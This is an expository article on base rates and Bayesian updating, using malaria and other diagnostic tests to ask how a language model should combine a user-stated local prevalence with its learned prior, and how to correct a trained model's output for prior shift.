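# Should an AI defer to local base rates it was never trained on?

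## Base rates, priors and the question of whose to use

A base rate is how common something is in a stated population. A disease's base rate is its prevalence, the share of the population that has it. Doctors, insurers and weather forecasters start from base rates and then adjust for the facts of the case in front of them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something similar, though nobody planned it. They learn expectations about how common things are from the very large amounts of text they are trained on, and those expectations shape their answers.

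A user may supply a base rate that differs from the one the model learned. A nurse might type that a quarter of the feverish patients at her clinic have malaria, while the model's training data suggest a much lower share. The two numbers can't both be right for that clinic, and the advice she gets depends on how the model combines them.

### Two clinics, one test

Suppose a malaria test comes back positive for 95% of people who have malaria (its sensitivity) and negative for 95% of people who don't (its specificity). Real tests come close to this. *Rapid diagnostic tests for diagnosing malaria*, a 2011 Cochrane review of 74 studies, gives an average sensitivity of 95.0% and specificity of 95.2% for tests that detect a parasite protein called HRP-2, though results varied a lot between studies. Two clinics use the test on patients with fever. At the first clinic, 1% of these patients have malaria,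 and at the second, 25% do. One patient at each clinic tests positive. How likely is each of them to have malaria?

The answer is easiest to see by counting people, a format psychologists call natural frequencies. If each clinic has 10,000 patients, 100 at the first have malaria, and 95 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without malaria, 5%, or 495, also test positive. So only 95 of the 590 positive results are real, or about 16%. At the second clinic, 2,500 patients have malaria and 2,375 of them test positive, along with 375 of the 7,500 who don't have it. So 2,375 of the 2,750 positive results are real, or about 86%.

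In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?* (1996), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recalls working out what a positive result would mean on the drive to an HIV test that the US immigration office required. Of every 10,000 German men, he reckoned, about 2 had the virus and would test positive, as would about 50 of those without it, so a positive result would mean a 2 in 52 chance that he was infected. When he and a colleague gave experimental subjects similar problems expressed as counts, about half of the answers were exactly right.

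Base rates commonly differ between clinics, though rarely by as much as 1% against 25%. *Prevalence of malaria among febrile patients and assessment of efficacy of artemether-lumefantrine* reports on two health centres in Dolisie, in the Republic of the Congo, where microscopy found malaria in 21.0% of feverish patients at one and 32.4% at the other. Such differences affect how often an AI diagnostic tool's positive results are right. In *MalariaNet*, Hou, He and colleagues (2026) built a small neural network that spots malaria parasites in blood-cell images. They calculated that, with the same error rates, its positive results would be right 26.8% of the time at 1% prevalence and 90.1% of the time at 20%.

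### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the same answers with less counting. A prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before weighing the evidence of the case, and a posterior is the probability after weighing it. Both are easier to handle as odds: a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1−p), so 25% is 1 to 3 and 1% is 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive result has a 95% chance of appearing in someone with malaria and a 5% chance in someone without, so its likelihood ratio is 95/5 = 19. Then:

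posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

At the first clinic this gives odds of 1/99 × 19 = 19/99, a probability of 16%. At the second it gives odds of 1/3 × 19 = 19/3, a probability of 86%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale (with natural logarithms), the first clinic starts at −4.60 and the second at −1.10. A positive test adds 2.94 to either, so the clinics remain 3.5 units apart. Adding more shared evidence doesn't change that gap, so an error in the prior log-odds carries over in full to the posterior log-odds.

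A base rate is a fact about a population, whereas a prior is a probability that a person or program starts from. The clinic's prevalence is a sensible prior for a feverish patient if the nurse knows nothing else about them. As she learns more, the prior changes. If the positive patient at the first clinic takes a second test whose errors are independent of the first, the 16% becomes the new prior, and another positive result raises it to 78%. McCauley (1996) argued that for a Bayesian the only difference between base-rate information and information about the individual is "which comes first".

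Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in five cases given a 20% probability should turn out positive. Calibration on a pooled population doesn't guarantee calibration within each group. Across the two clinics, 2,470 of the 3,340 positive results are real, or 74%. A model that answered "74%" to every positive result would be perfectly calibrated on the pooled patients but badly wrong at both clinics.

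All of this assumes that the test performs equally well in both places, which is doubtful for malaria. Abeku, Kristan and colleagues (2008), in *Determinants of the accuracy of rapid diagnostic tests in malaria case management*, warn that HRP-2 tests can lose specificity where transmission is intense, because the protein stays in the blood after past infections. *Field performance of the SD Bioline Malaria Ag P.f. rapid diagnostic test*, a study of young children in Nigeria, found a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 75.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. With that ratio, a positive result at the 25% clinic would mean a 54% chance of malaria rather than 86%, so anyone using the correct local base rate still needs to check the likelihood ratio.

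### Where a model's own expectation comes from

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and as a by-product it learns expectations about how common things are. These expectations are its learned prior, whether or not the model can state them.

A language model's priors come from how often people write about things. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) defines the prior for an association as its share of the counts. If a term occurs 1,000 times in the training text, and 300 of those occurrences are with a particular partner, the prior for that pairing is 0.3. On this account, a frequent pairing can win out over a rarer one even when the evidence in the prompt favours the rarer one.

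People don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Newspapers report plane crashes but not uneventful landings. A model's expectation for malaria could be too high because so much is written about outbreaks, or too low because so much writing about fever comes from countries without malaria. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) measured this gap by counting how often diseases appear alongside mentions of race and gender in text of the kind used for training, then comparing those associations with the output of OpenAI's GPT-4 and with actual prevalence in the United States.

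Training on hospital records would not fully solve this. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that patients' demographic and economic circumstances affect what clinicians record, when, and how accurately, and that billing and test-ordering habits also affect the records. A model trained on them therefore learns how often hospitals record a condition, which may differ from how often patients have it.

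In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) treated a model's answers as if they were the sum of a fixed prior and the evidence in the prompt, on a logarithmic scale like the one above, and worked backwards to the prior. In one experiment they gave models random strings of letters and asked how far along the alphabet someone had shifted an original message to produce them. Nothing in a random string favours any of the 26 possible shifts, but all three models tested had clear preferences, each with its own pattern. Cheng and colleagues call the prior a summary of behaviour and deny that it is an object stored inside the model, which is the safer way to read "learned prior".

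In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), researchers asked language models for a coin flip in 50 different wordings. Every model tested was biased towards heads, and the bias was about as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

Some of a model's apparent priors are only reactions to how a question is phrased. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) covers 4,442 families of opinion questions. When asked directly, models repeatedly favoured one answer in between 36% and 78% of the families, depending on the model. Only about a quarter of those favourites persisted when the researchers recast the question as a scenario. Those that did were much more likely to match the model's top answer after its initial training on raw text, which suggests that they came from that training. The questions concerned opinions, not frequencies, but for base rates too, one answer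 to one prompt is weak evidence of what a model has absorbed.

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* that models closely track the distributions in their training text but take almost no account of where the text came from or how valid it is. A model's learned prior for malaria may therefore come with no indication of which country or decade it describes. The model also usually can't tell where or when someone is using it unless the user or the surrounding software puts that into the conversation. Even the season matters for malaria. Hou and colleagues give 1% as typical of a dry season in an area of moderate transmission and 20% as typical of a peak-season epidemic. A nurse who types in a local figure gives the model information it has no other way to get.

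### Four things to do with a stated base rate

A stated base rate is a figure for the local frequency that the user gives in the conversation, such as the one in the nurse's message. The model can ignore it, use it in place of its own expectation, blend the two, or ask for more information. To see how these options differ, suppose the model's learned prior for malaria in a feverish patient is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and a positive test raises those to even odds.

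| What the model does | Answer at the 1% clinic | Answer at the 25% clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the stated figure | 50% | 50% |
| Uses the stated figure instead of its own | 16% | 86% |
| Blends the two, halfway in log-odds | 30% | 72% |

If the nurse's figures are sound, ignoring them is the worst of these options. The model's estimate is then three times the true risk at one clinic and more than a third too low at the other. Ignoring a figure is in effect a judgment about its source, though it can look like caution. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit in a game where a language model judges which of two urns a coloured chip came from, with help from a simulated reporter whose reliability it has to estimate. If the model estimates that reliability at one half, the same as a coin toss, the report has no effect on its answer,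 and one half is also the value it uses when it declines to assess the reporter. A model that ignores a nurse's figure likewise gives it zero weight, whether or not it has a reason to.

Replacement gives the right answer when the figure is an accurate count of the right patients. When the figure is wrong, the full error carries into the calculation. If the nurse's 25% dates from the rainy season and the true rate is now 1%, the model will answer 86% where 16% is correct. Replacement can also go too far. The stated figure should replace only the model's estimate of how common malaria is, not what it has learned about how malaria looks and how well tests detect it. A model that answers "25%" when asked about a patient who has just tested positive has repeated the base rate and ignored the test result.

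Blending makes sense when the local figure is unreliable. If "a quarter of our patients" means one patient out of four last Tuesday, a broader average can improve the estimate. It can barely improve a figure counted over thousands of patients, and the halfway blend in the table is wrong at both clinics for no benefit. A compromise between a sound local count and an expectation formed from text about other places may describe no population at all, so the weights need a better justification than splitting the difference.

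The remaining option is to ask where the 25% comes from and whether it counts all patients with fever or only the ones someone decided to test. A short question like this can prevent the worst errors of replacing one base rate with another, but it takes time, and the user may not know the answer. Sometimes no answer could change the advice. After a negative test, the chance of malaria is about 0.05% at the first clinic and 1.7% at the second. If the nurse would send both patients home, asking about prevalence only delays the advice.

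### What people do, and when they are right to do it

People faced with the same choice tend towards the first policy. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave subjects short personality sketches and asked for the probability that each described an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the second group should have been 5.44 times those in the first, whatever the sketch contained, so if the first group answered 50%, the second should have answered 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%. When asked about a man picked at random, with no description, subjects used the figures correctly and answered 30% and 70%. But when given a sketch written to contain nothing useful about the man's profession, both groups answered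 50%.

Practice only partly corrects people's neglect of base rates. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave people a base rate of 15% and a signal that was right 80% of the time, which makes the correct probability after a positive signal 41%. Over 200 rounds, with the true outcome shown after each, the average answer fell only from 64% to 54%. A second group, who never saw the two figures and had to learn from outcomes alone, ended closer to the correct answer, at 46%. Misplaced confidence seems to explain much of the gap, since a third group, who saw the figures but were told after the first round if their answer was wrong, finished at 42%.

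In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Jonathan Koehler (1996) argued that psychologists had oversold the idea that people ignore base rates. He reviewed the experiments and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when the rates are reliable and more informative than the details of the case. He also objected to judging people against Bayes' rule without checking that its assumptions hold, because base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. On this view, the weight a base rate deserves depends on how relevant and reliable it is.

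The objection does not excuse the subjects who answered 50% and 55%, because their base rate was exact and they had no reason to doubt it. That certainty also makes the experiment a poor guide to ordinary life. A commentary on Koehler's article, printed just before Gigerenzer's, says the 30 engineers and 70 lawyers "might as well come from God". The experimenter stipulates that the figure is true, so using it can only help. A nurse's 25% has no such guarantee, since even an accurate count may describe a different group of people from the one her patient belongs to.

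## From a local prevalence to one patient's probability

Suppose the nurse has found a published malaria prevalence for her district and wants a pre-test probability, meaning her estimate, before seeing the test result, of how likely her patient is to have malaria. The published figure is only a starting point. It may describe people unlike her patient, and the survey team may have detected malaria by a different method from hers. Her test may also be less accurate on her patients than it was in the studies that evaluated it.

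### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the population that a base rate describes. For malaria in one district, the nurse could use everyone who lives there, everyone who comes to the clinic with a fever, or everyone the clinic tests for malaria. The rates differ because infected people are more likely to fall ill and staff tend to test patients who look as if they have malaria. The table below uses invented rates and the same test as before, with a likelihood ratio of 19 for a positive result.

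| Reference class | Share with malaria | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the district | 2% | 28% | 0.1% |
| Everyone at the clinic with a fever | 20% | 83% | 1.3% |
| Everyone sent for the test | 40% | 93% | 3.4% |

All three rates could be true of the same district on the same day. The 2% figure is accurate, but it describes the wrong group for estimating a feverish clinic patient's probability of malaria. If a user tells a language model that "malaria prevalence here is 2%", those words don't identify which group the user means.

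Sore throats are a real example of the same spread. Mustafa and Ghaffari (2020), in *Diagnostic Methods, Clinical Guidelines, and Antibiotic Treatment for Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, estimate that 5–15% of US sore throats in adults and 15–35% in children involve strep bacteria. *Molecular Diagnostics for Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, a Belgian paper, reports strep in 19% of the throat swabs that one laboratory received over a year. It gives a probability of about 56% for patients who meet all four Centor criteria, which are fever, coated tonsils, swollen neck glands and no cough. An adult who meets all four and has a swab taken belongs to all three groups, with rates of 5–15%, 19% and about 56%.

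Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite predictions for an Englishman with tuberculosis. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Venn's patient, that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis living in Madeira, if there are enough recorded cases.

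The two halves of Reichenbach's rule conflict, because each added detail makes the class more like the patient but leaves fewer people in it. *Identifying subgroups with decreased performance on malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Malawi* (Guenther, Sixpence and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,108 visits to two rural health centres, of which only seven were by infants under one year old. The rapid test detected one of the three infected infants, which gives a sensitivity of 33%, but three cases are too few to make that figure reliable. For an infant, a figure from a wider age group is probably a better guide.

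Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, argued that the reference class problem affects any theory of which probabilities a person ought to hold, not just theories that define probability as a frequency. He proposed treating conditional probability as the basic notion, so that a probability is always a probability given something. A prevalence figure that comes without its "given" is incomplete, and the nurse or the model has to supply it.

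A national average is a common example of a base rate drawn from too wide a group. Kovor and Osei (2026), in *Multi-scenario evaluation of federated learning for privacy-preserving malaria prediction*, used surveys of 10,287 young children in Ghana, where regional malaria prevalence ranged from 2.9% in Greater Accra to 30.1% in the region with the highest rate. A positive test with a likelihood ratio of 19 would mean a 36% chance of infection in Greater Accra and an 89% chance in the highest-prevalence region. Because these rates come from household surveys, they describe children in general, not children with a fever.

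### Counting the same evidence twice

Narrowing the reference class to patients who share a finding gives the same probability as updating on that finding. PCR, a laboratory test for parasite DNA, found malaria parasites at 535 of the 1,108 visits to the Malawian health centres, or 48%. Staff measured a temperature of at least 37.5°C at 33% of the visits with parasites and 10% of those without, so a measured fever has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. Multiplying the odds of parasites, 535 to 573, by 3.3 gives odds of about 3.1 to 1, or a probability of 76%. Counting only the visits with a measured fever gives the same answer, because PCR found parasites at 177 of those 234 visits.

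The nurse can do either of these but not both. If she starts from 76%, which already applies to feverish patients, and multiplies the odds by 3.3 because her patient has a fever, she counts the fever twice and gets 91%. A language model can make the same mistake when a user gives the rate among feverish patients and then lists fever among the symptoms. Symptoms can also be counted twice when the starting rate is for people sent for the test, because staff have already used the symptoms to decide whom to send.

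A paper can also state a conditional probability backwards. Guenther and colleagues write that the chance of a positive rapid test was 62% in the rainy season and 33% in the dry season. Their table shows 252 positive tests at 621 rainy-season visits, which is 41%. The 62% matches another entry in the table, the share of all positive tests that fell in the rainy season. A nurse who quoted the paper correctly in a chat would therefore overstate the rainy-season rate by half.

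### How the survey team measured malaria

*First report of pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions* (Louis, Mazigo and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 1,582 people at referral hospitals in the Malawian cities of Lilongwe and Mzuzu. Nearly everyone was tested with three methods, and the share of positive results depended heavily on the method.

| Method | Positive in Lilongwe | Positive in Mzuzu |
|---|---|---|
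| Microscopy | 30.6% | 21.0% |
| Rapid test | 53.4% | 21.2% |
| PCR | 54.0% | 23.9% |

Malaria is about one and a half times as common in Lilongwe as in Mzuzu when measured by microscopy, and two and a half times as common when measured by rapid test. The paper's abstract gives prevalences of 45.2% and 22.9%, which don't match the results of any of the three methods in its table. A user could therefore cite the study and still give a model a rate that none of the methods produced.

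The methods disagree because they detect different things. Microscopy depends on the skill of the person reading the slide and misses infections with few parasites. The rapid test can stay positive for weeks after the parasites have gone. PCR detects very small numbers of parasites, which may not be the cause of the patient's illness.

If the test's error rates are known, some algebra can convert one kind of rate into another. Positive results come from infected people whom the test catches and from uninfected people whom it wrongly flags, so:

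true rate = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Measured against PCR, the rapid test had a sensitivity of 78.5% and a specificity of 93.6% across the two cities. It was positive for 29.2% of people tested. Correcting for the test's errors gives an estimated prevalence of 31.6%, close to the 31.4% that PCR found. But the same correction is less accurate when applied to each city separately. It gives 65% for Lilongwe, where PCR found 54%, and 21% for Mzuzu, where PCR found 24%. The test's error rates therefore probably differed between the cities, and the pooled figures don't describe either city well.

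The people tested also differed. Louis and colleagues recruited whoever was available at the hospitals, whether or not anyone suspected malaria. In Lilongwe, 114 of the 121 people with parasites under the microscope had no malaria symptoms, whereas nearly everyone with parasites in Mzuzu did have symptoms. Lilongwe's 53.4% therefore mostly reflects people who carry parasites without feeling ill, so it is a poor pre-test probability for someone with a fever. The nurse usually needs to know whether malaria is causing the illness, and a carrier who catches flu will have both a fever and a positive malaria test.

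### When the same test means something different

The most common rapid malaria tests detect the protein HRP2 and also pick up a similar protein, HRP3. Some malaria parasites have lost the genes for both. Louis and colleagues found both genes missing in 15.0% of the infected samples they analysed from Lilongwe and 10.4% of those from Mzuzu. The rapid test missed all 48 of these infections. The World Health Organization advises countries to reconsider an HRP2 test once gene deletions cause it to miss more than 5% of clinical infections.

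Missing genes make negative results less reliable, and affect positive results far less. Suppose the test catches 95% of ordinary infections and none of the 15% that lack both genes. Its overall sensitivity falls to about 81%. At a clinic where a quarter of feverish patients have malaria, the chance of malaria after a positive result falls from 86% to 84%, while the chance after a negative result rises from 1.7% to 6.3%. A nurse who knew the exact local prevalence would still reassure too many patients if she relied on the accuracy printed on the box.

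The 15% may overstate the problem for people who are ill. Samples from Lilongwe with both genes missing averaged only 26 parasites per microlitre of blood, compared with more than 17,000 in samples with both genes present. Rapid tests often miss infections below 100 to 500 parasites per microlitre, even without deletions. Low densities also make it harder for a laboratory to confirm that a gene is absent, so the WHO recommends looking for deletions in patients with symptoms.

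Parasite density also helps explain why the rapid test's accuracy varied with age in the other Malawian study. Guenther and colleagues found that the test detected 86% of infections in children aged 5 to 8 but only 38% in adults aged 25 to 40. Older patients tended to have fewer parasites, which previous studies attribute to immunity built up over years of exposure. If the study's overall specificity of 91% applies at both ages, a six-year-old who tests negative at the 25% clinic still has a 5% chance of infection, and a thirty-year-old has a 19% chance. Some of the infections missed in adults may be harmless, since PCR also detects parasites that aren't making anyone ill.

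This is an example of the spectrum effect: a test's measured accuracy depends on the mix of severe, mild and borderline cases among the people who take it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100–140 and only 3.8 in people with higher pressure. A positive result would therefore raise a 10% pre-test probability to 65% in the first group and 30% in the second. The article also describes a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed sensitivity or specificity changing with prevalence. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. Even at the low end of that range, for a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity, a rise in prevalence from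 5% to 25% would cut specificity to 93% and the likelihood ratio from 19 to below 14.

A later, much larger analysis of 6,909 accuracy studies found that sensitivity rises and specificity falls as prevalence increases. *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, a letter in reply, argues that researchers should have expected this pattern because the studies cover different tests for different diseases, and a rare disease calls for a very specific test. The objection has some force, but the analysis compared studies within each meta-analysis, where the test and the disease are usually similar.

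Prevalence doesn't cause these changes by itself. Adding healthy people to a waiting room doesn't change how well a test detects the sick ones. But places with more disease often have different kinds of patients, both sick and healthy. For example, where transmission is intense, more uninfected people carry HRP2 left over from past infections, which makes rapid tests less specific. So when the nurse looks up her test's accuracy, she should prefer studies from places with similar prevalence.

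### Whether local rates improve diagnosis

Andrew Fine, Victor Nizet and Kenneth Mandl (2011) tested whether local rates help diagnose strep throat, using records of 82,062 visits to a chain of US retail clinics. For each visit, they calculated what share of local strep tests had come back positive in the previous 14 days and used it to adjust the patient's Centor score. If the share was above 30%, for example, they treated a score of 1 as a 2. This follows the same logic as the odds form of Bayes' rule, where a rise in the local rate from 20% to 30% multiplies every patient's odds by 1.7. The adjustment finds more true cases when strep is common, but it also produces more false alarms. Because the study was retrospective, it doesn't show what doctors would have done with the adjusted scores.

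*A modular approach to integrating multiple data sources into real-time clinical prediction* (Brintz, Haaland and colleagues, 2021) built local rates into a model for childhood diarrhoea. The model was meant to identify children whose diarrhoea was purely viral, because antibiotics do nothing for them. The data came from a study in seven African and Asian countries and covered 3,366 children with a known cause of illness. The basic model used the child's age, blood in the stool, vomiting, breastfeeding and upper-arm circumference. The researchers converted its output into a likelihood ratio and multiplied this by pre-test odds, which they took from the share of viral cases at the same site around the same time of year.

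They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random viral case above a random non-viral one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Adding the local rate raised the AUC from 0.809 to 0.839. In the test set, doctors had given antibiotics to 166 children whose illness was purely viral. At a cut-off that correctly classified 90% of non-viral cases, the basic model identified 66 of these children and the model with local rates identified 88. Mistakes in the other direction fell slightly, from 31 to 29.

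The change in AUC varied widely between countries. It rose from 0.78 to 0.89 in The Gambia and from 0.77 to 0.88 in Mozambique, did not rise in Pakistan or Mali, and fell from 0.95 to 0.91 in Bangladesh. Each country had between 66 and 141 test patients, so much of this variation could be chance.

More local information didn't always help either. Adding separate likelihood ratios for weather and season tended to make the predictions worse. Multiplying likelihood ratios is only valid if the pieces of evidence are independent once the true cause is known, and weather and season largely overlap. Multiplying their ratios therefore counts the same evidence twice, as with the fever, but the error is harder to notice here. In a simulation with two strongly correlated pieces of evidence, treating them as independent gave an AUC of 0.725, while modelling them jointly gave 0.830.

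Garbern, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of a mobile clinical decision support system*, then tested the diarrhoea models on new patients in Bangladesh and Mali. They enrolled 302 children and identified a cause for 199. Adding the historical local rate lowered the AUC from 0.744 to 0.702, although the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, but it gave the best calibration of any version. The basic model's predictions were too high on average, with an error of −0.21 (0 is ideal). The local rate brought that error to 0.04 and the calibration slope from 1.25 to 1.06 (1 is ideal).

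AUC is a poor way to judge a local base rate, so these results are not as contradictory as they look. If every patient at a clinic has the same pre-test odds, changing those odds moves all their probabilities in the same direction and doesn't change their ranking, which is all AUC measures. A local rate can improve the ranking only when it varies between patients, for instance across seasons or sites. Garbern and colleagues enrolled children for about two months at each site, so the season could hardly vary within a site. A base rate mainly corrects the size of the probabilities, which matters a great deal to a doctor who has to decide whether a predicted 40% is accurate.

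The validation also showed that a symptom's meaning can shift. At first, nearly every parent in Bangladesh said their child had been vomiting, because some counted milk or rehydration fluid that the child had brought back up. The team reworded the question partway through. Including the children assessed before the rewording lowered the basic model's AUC in Bangladesh from 0.69 to 0.61. A correct local prevalence could not have fixed this, because the problem was in the symptom data.

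Suitable local data are often hard to get. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, a review of 38 studies, found that 18 used environmental or climate data, and warns that routine surveillance may not supply the detailed information some of the best models need. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, note that the Istanbul doctors they studied usually don't have access to up-to-date prevalence figures for major diseases. If a doctor in that position gives a chatbot a prevalence figure, it may be a guess.

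### When a different probability changes the treatment

A more accurate probability helps the patient only if it leads to a different decision. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when it does in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when:

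p > H / (B + H)

If the benefit of treating a real case of malaria is nine times the harm of an unnecessary course of drugs, the threshold for treatment is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. The ratio of nine is only an illustration. The threshold would be higher for a more dangerous drug and lower for a more dangerous disease.

A test is worth doing only if its result could move the patient across the threshold. With the malaria test used so far, a positive result multiplies the odds by 19 and a negative result divides them by 19. A patient whose pre-test probability is below about 0.6% stays under the 10% threshold even after a positive result, so the nurse can skip both the test and the treatment. Above about 68%, the patient stays over the threshold even after a negative result, so she should treat straight away. Between these, she should test and act on the result. Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for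 the risks of the test itself, which narrow this middle range, but those risks are tiny for a finger-prick test.

Both clinics in the earlier example, at 1% and 25%, fall inside the middle range, so at either one the nurse should treat after a positive result and not after a negative one. The advice is the same even though the probability after a positive test is five times as high at the 25% clinic.

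Under other assumptions, the local figure determines whether a positive result justifies treatment. If the treatment were risky enough to put the threshold at 50%, a positive result would justify it only at the second clinic. The same happens at the 10% threshold with a weaker test. The Nigerian field study of young children implied a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, and with that ratio a positive result at the 1% clinic means only a 3.5% chance of malaria. How much a stated base rate matters therefore depends on the threshold and the quality of the test, and a model needs at least a rough estimate of both.

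Prevalence can also affect which test is worth buying. Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis, with sensitivities of 81% and 88%. Among 1,000 people, the more sensitive test would find one or two extra cases if 2% are infected and 21 if 30% are.

### How clinicians and GPT-4 estimated the same probabilities

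Clinicians often get the starting probability badly wrong. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2018 and 2019. In four questions about realistic patients, respondents estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The fifth question was about an imaginary test for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The researchers compared the answers with ranges an expert panel had drawn from published evidence.

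In October 2023, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave the same five cases to OpenAI's GPT-4, running each one 100 times (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*). The table shows the median answers from both studies.

| Case | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| Pneumonia, after positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
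| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| Breast cancer, after positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Heart disease, before stress test | 1–4% | 10% | 3% |
| Heart disease, after positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Urinary infection, before urine culture | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |
| Urinary infection, after positive culture | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| Imaginary disease, after positive test | 2% | 95% | 2% |

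Morgan and colleagues separated errors in clinicians' starting probabilities from errors in how they weighed test results. Dividing a clinician's odds after the test by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio the clinician was in effect using. For a positive urine culture, the median ratio was 9.0, exactly what the evidence supports. The clinicians' answers were still far too high because they started at 20% for a patient whose true probability was 1% at most. For the stress test, they also misjudged the test, using a ratio of 21 where the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7. After a negative mammogram, the median ratio was 1.0, so the typical clinician didn't lower the estimate at all.

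These errors appear to affect treatment. For the pneumonia patient, 99.6% of clinicians would give antibiotics after a positive X-ray and 72.5% would still give them after a negative one, so for most clinicians the result would not change the prescription. They put the probability of pneumonia after a negative X-ray at 50%, when the evidence supports 10–19%. A probability of 10–19% may still justify treatment, depending on the treatment threshold, but a clinician who believes it is 50% is basing the decision on the wrong risk.

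A correct local prevalence would help with the first kind of error, but only if clinicians used it. The answers to the question about the imaginary disease suggest they might not. The question stated the prevalence, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, and the median answer was still 95%. The right answer is 2%, because for every 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and about 50 healthy people also test positive.

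When Ataç and colleagues put similar questions to 414 family doctors in Istanbul, the median answer to the imaginary case was again 95%. The overestimates were smallest for COVID-19. The researchers attribute this to current guidance from the health ministry, which would support supplying local information. A simpler explanation is that the true probability after a positive COVID-19 test was already about 95%, which left little room to overestimate. After a negative test, the doctors said 50%, when the reference answer was 0.04%.

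GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before testing and after negative results, partly because its answers varied less from run to run. After positive results, it did better in two cases, about the same in two, and worse in the urinary infection case. That patient had bacteria in his urine but no infection that needed treatment. Some clinicians noticed this, while GPT-4 seems to have answered as if he had an infection, as the question implied.

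Applying the clinicians' test to GPT-4's median answers shows where the model went wrong. For heart disease it started at a reasonable 3%, but its jump to 69% implies a likelihood ratio of about 70, roughly thirty times the correct value for a stress test. For pneumonia its starting figure was already too high. Only the imaginary disease question stated both the prevalence and the test's accuracy, and there GPT-4 correctly answered 2% almost every time. Its errors therefore came from the numbers it had to supply, not from the arithmetic. These results date from 2023, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

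## Correcting a trained model's output for a new base rate

So far, the nurse has calculated a patient's probability of disease from a prevalence. A trained model outputs that probability directly, and its output already reflects how common the disease was in the training data. To use the model somewhere with a different prevalence, she has to replace the training base rate with the local one.

### Swapping one base rate for another

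Suppose a model estimates the probability of malaria from a patient's symptoms. In its training records, 30% of patients had malaria, and it outputs 60% for a patient at a clinic where only 5% of patients have it. By Bayes' rule, dividing the output odds by the training odds gives the likelihood ratio of the symptoms, which measures how strongly they indicate malaria. The output odds are 1.5 and the training odds are 3/7, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 ÷ (3/7) = 3.5. Multiplying the clinic's odds of 1/19 by 3.5 gives odds of 0.18, or a probability of about 16%.

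When there are several possible diagnoses, it is easier to work with probabilities:

new probability of a class ∝ model's probability × (new base rate / old base rate)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each result by the total so they add up to 1. Here malaria gets 0.60 × 0.05/0.30 = 0.100 and no malaria gets 0.40 × 0.95/0.70 = 0.543, so the corrected probability of malaria is 0.100/0.643, or about 16%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) derives this formula from Bayes' rule by assuming that each class looks the same in both places and only its frequency differs. Statisticians call this change prior shift, or label shift.

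For two classes the correction is a single addition:

new log-odds = model's log-odds + (log-odds of the new base rate − log-odds of the old one)

The bracket comes to −2.10 in this example, so the patient's log-odds fall from 0.41 to −1.69, which is again a probability of 16%. The log-odds of every other patient at the clinic also fall by 2.10. This correction doesn't require retraining the model. Developers could instead retrain it on records resampled to match the clinic's prevalence, but they would have to repeat this for every new prevalence.

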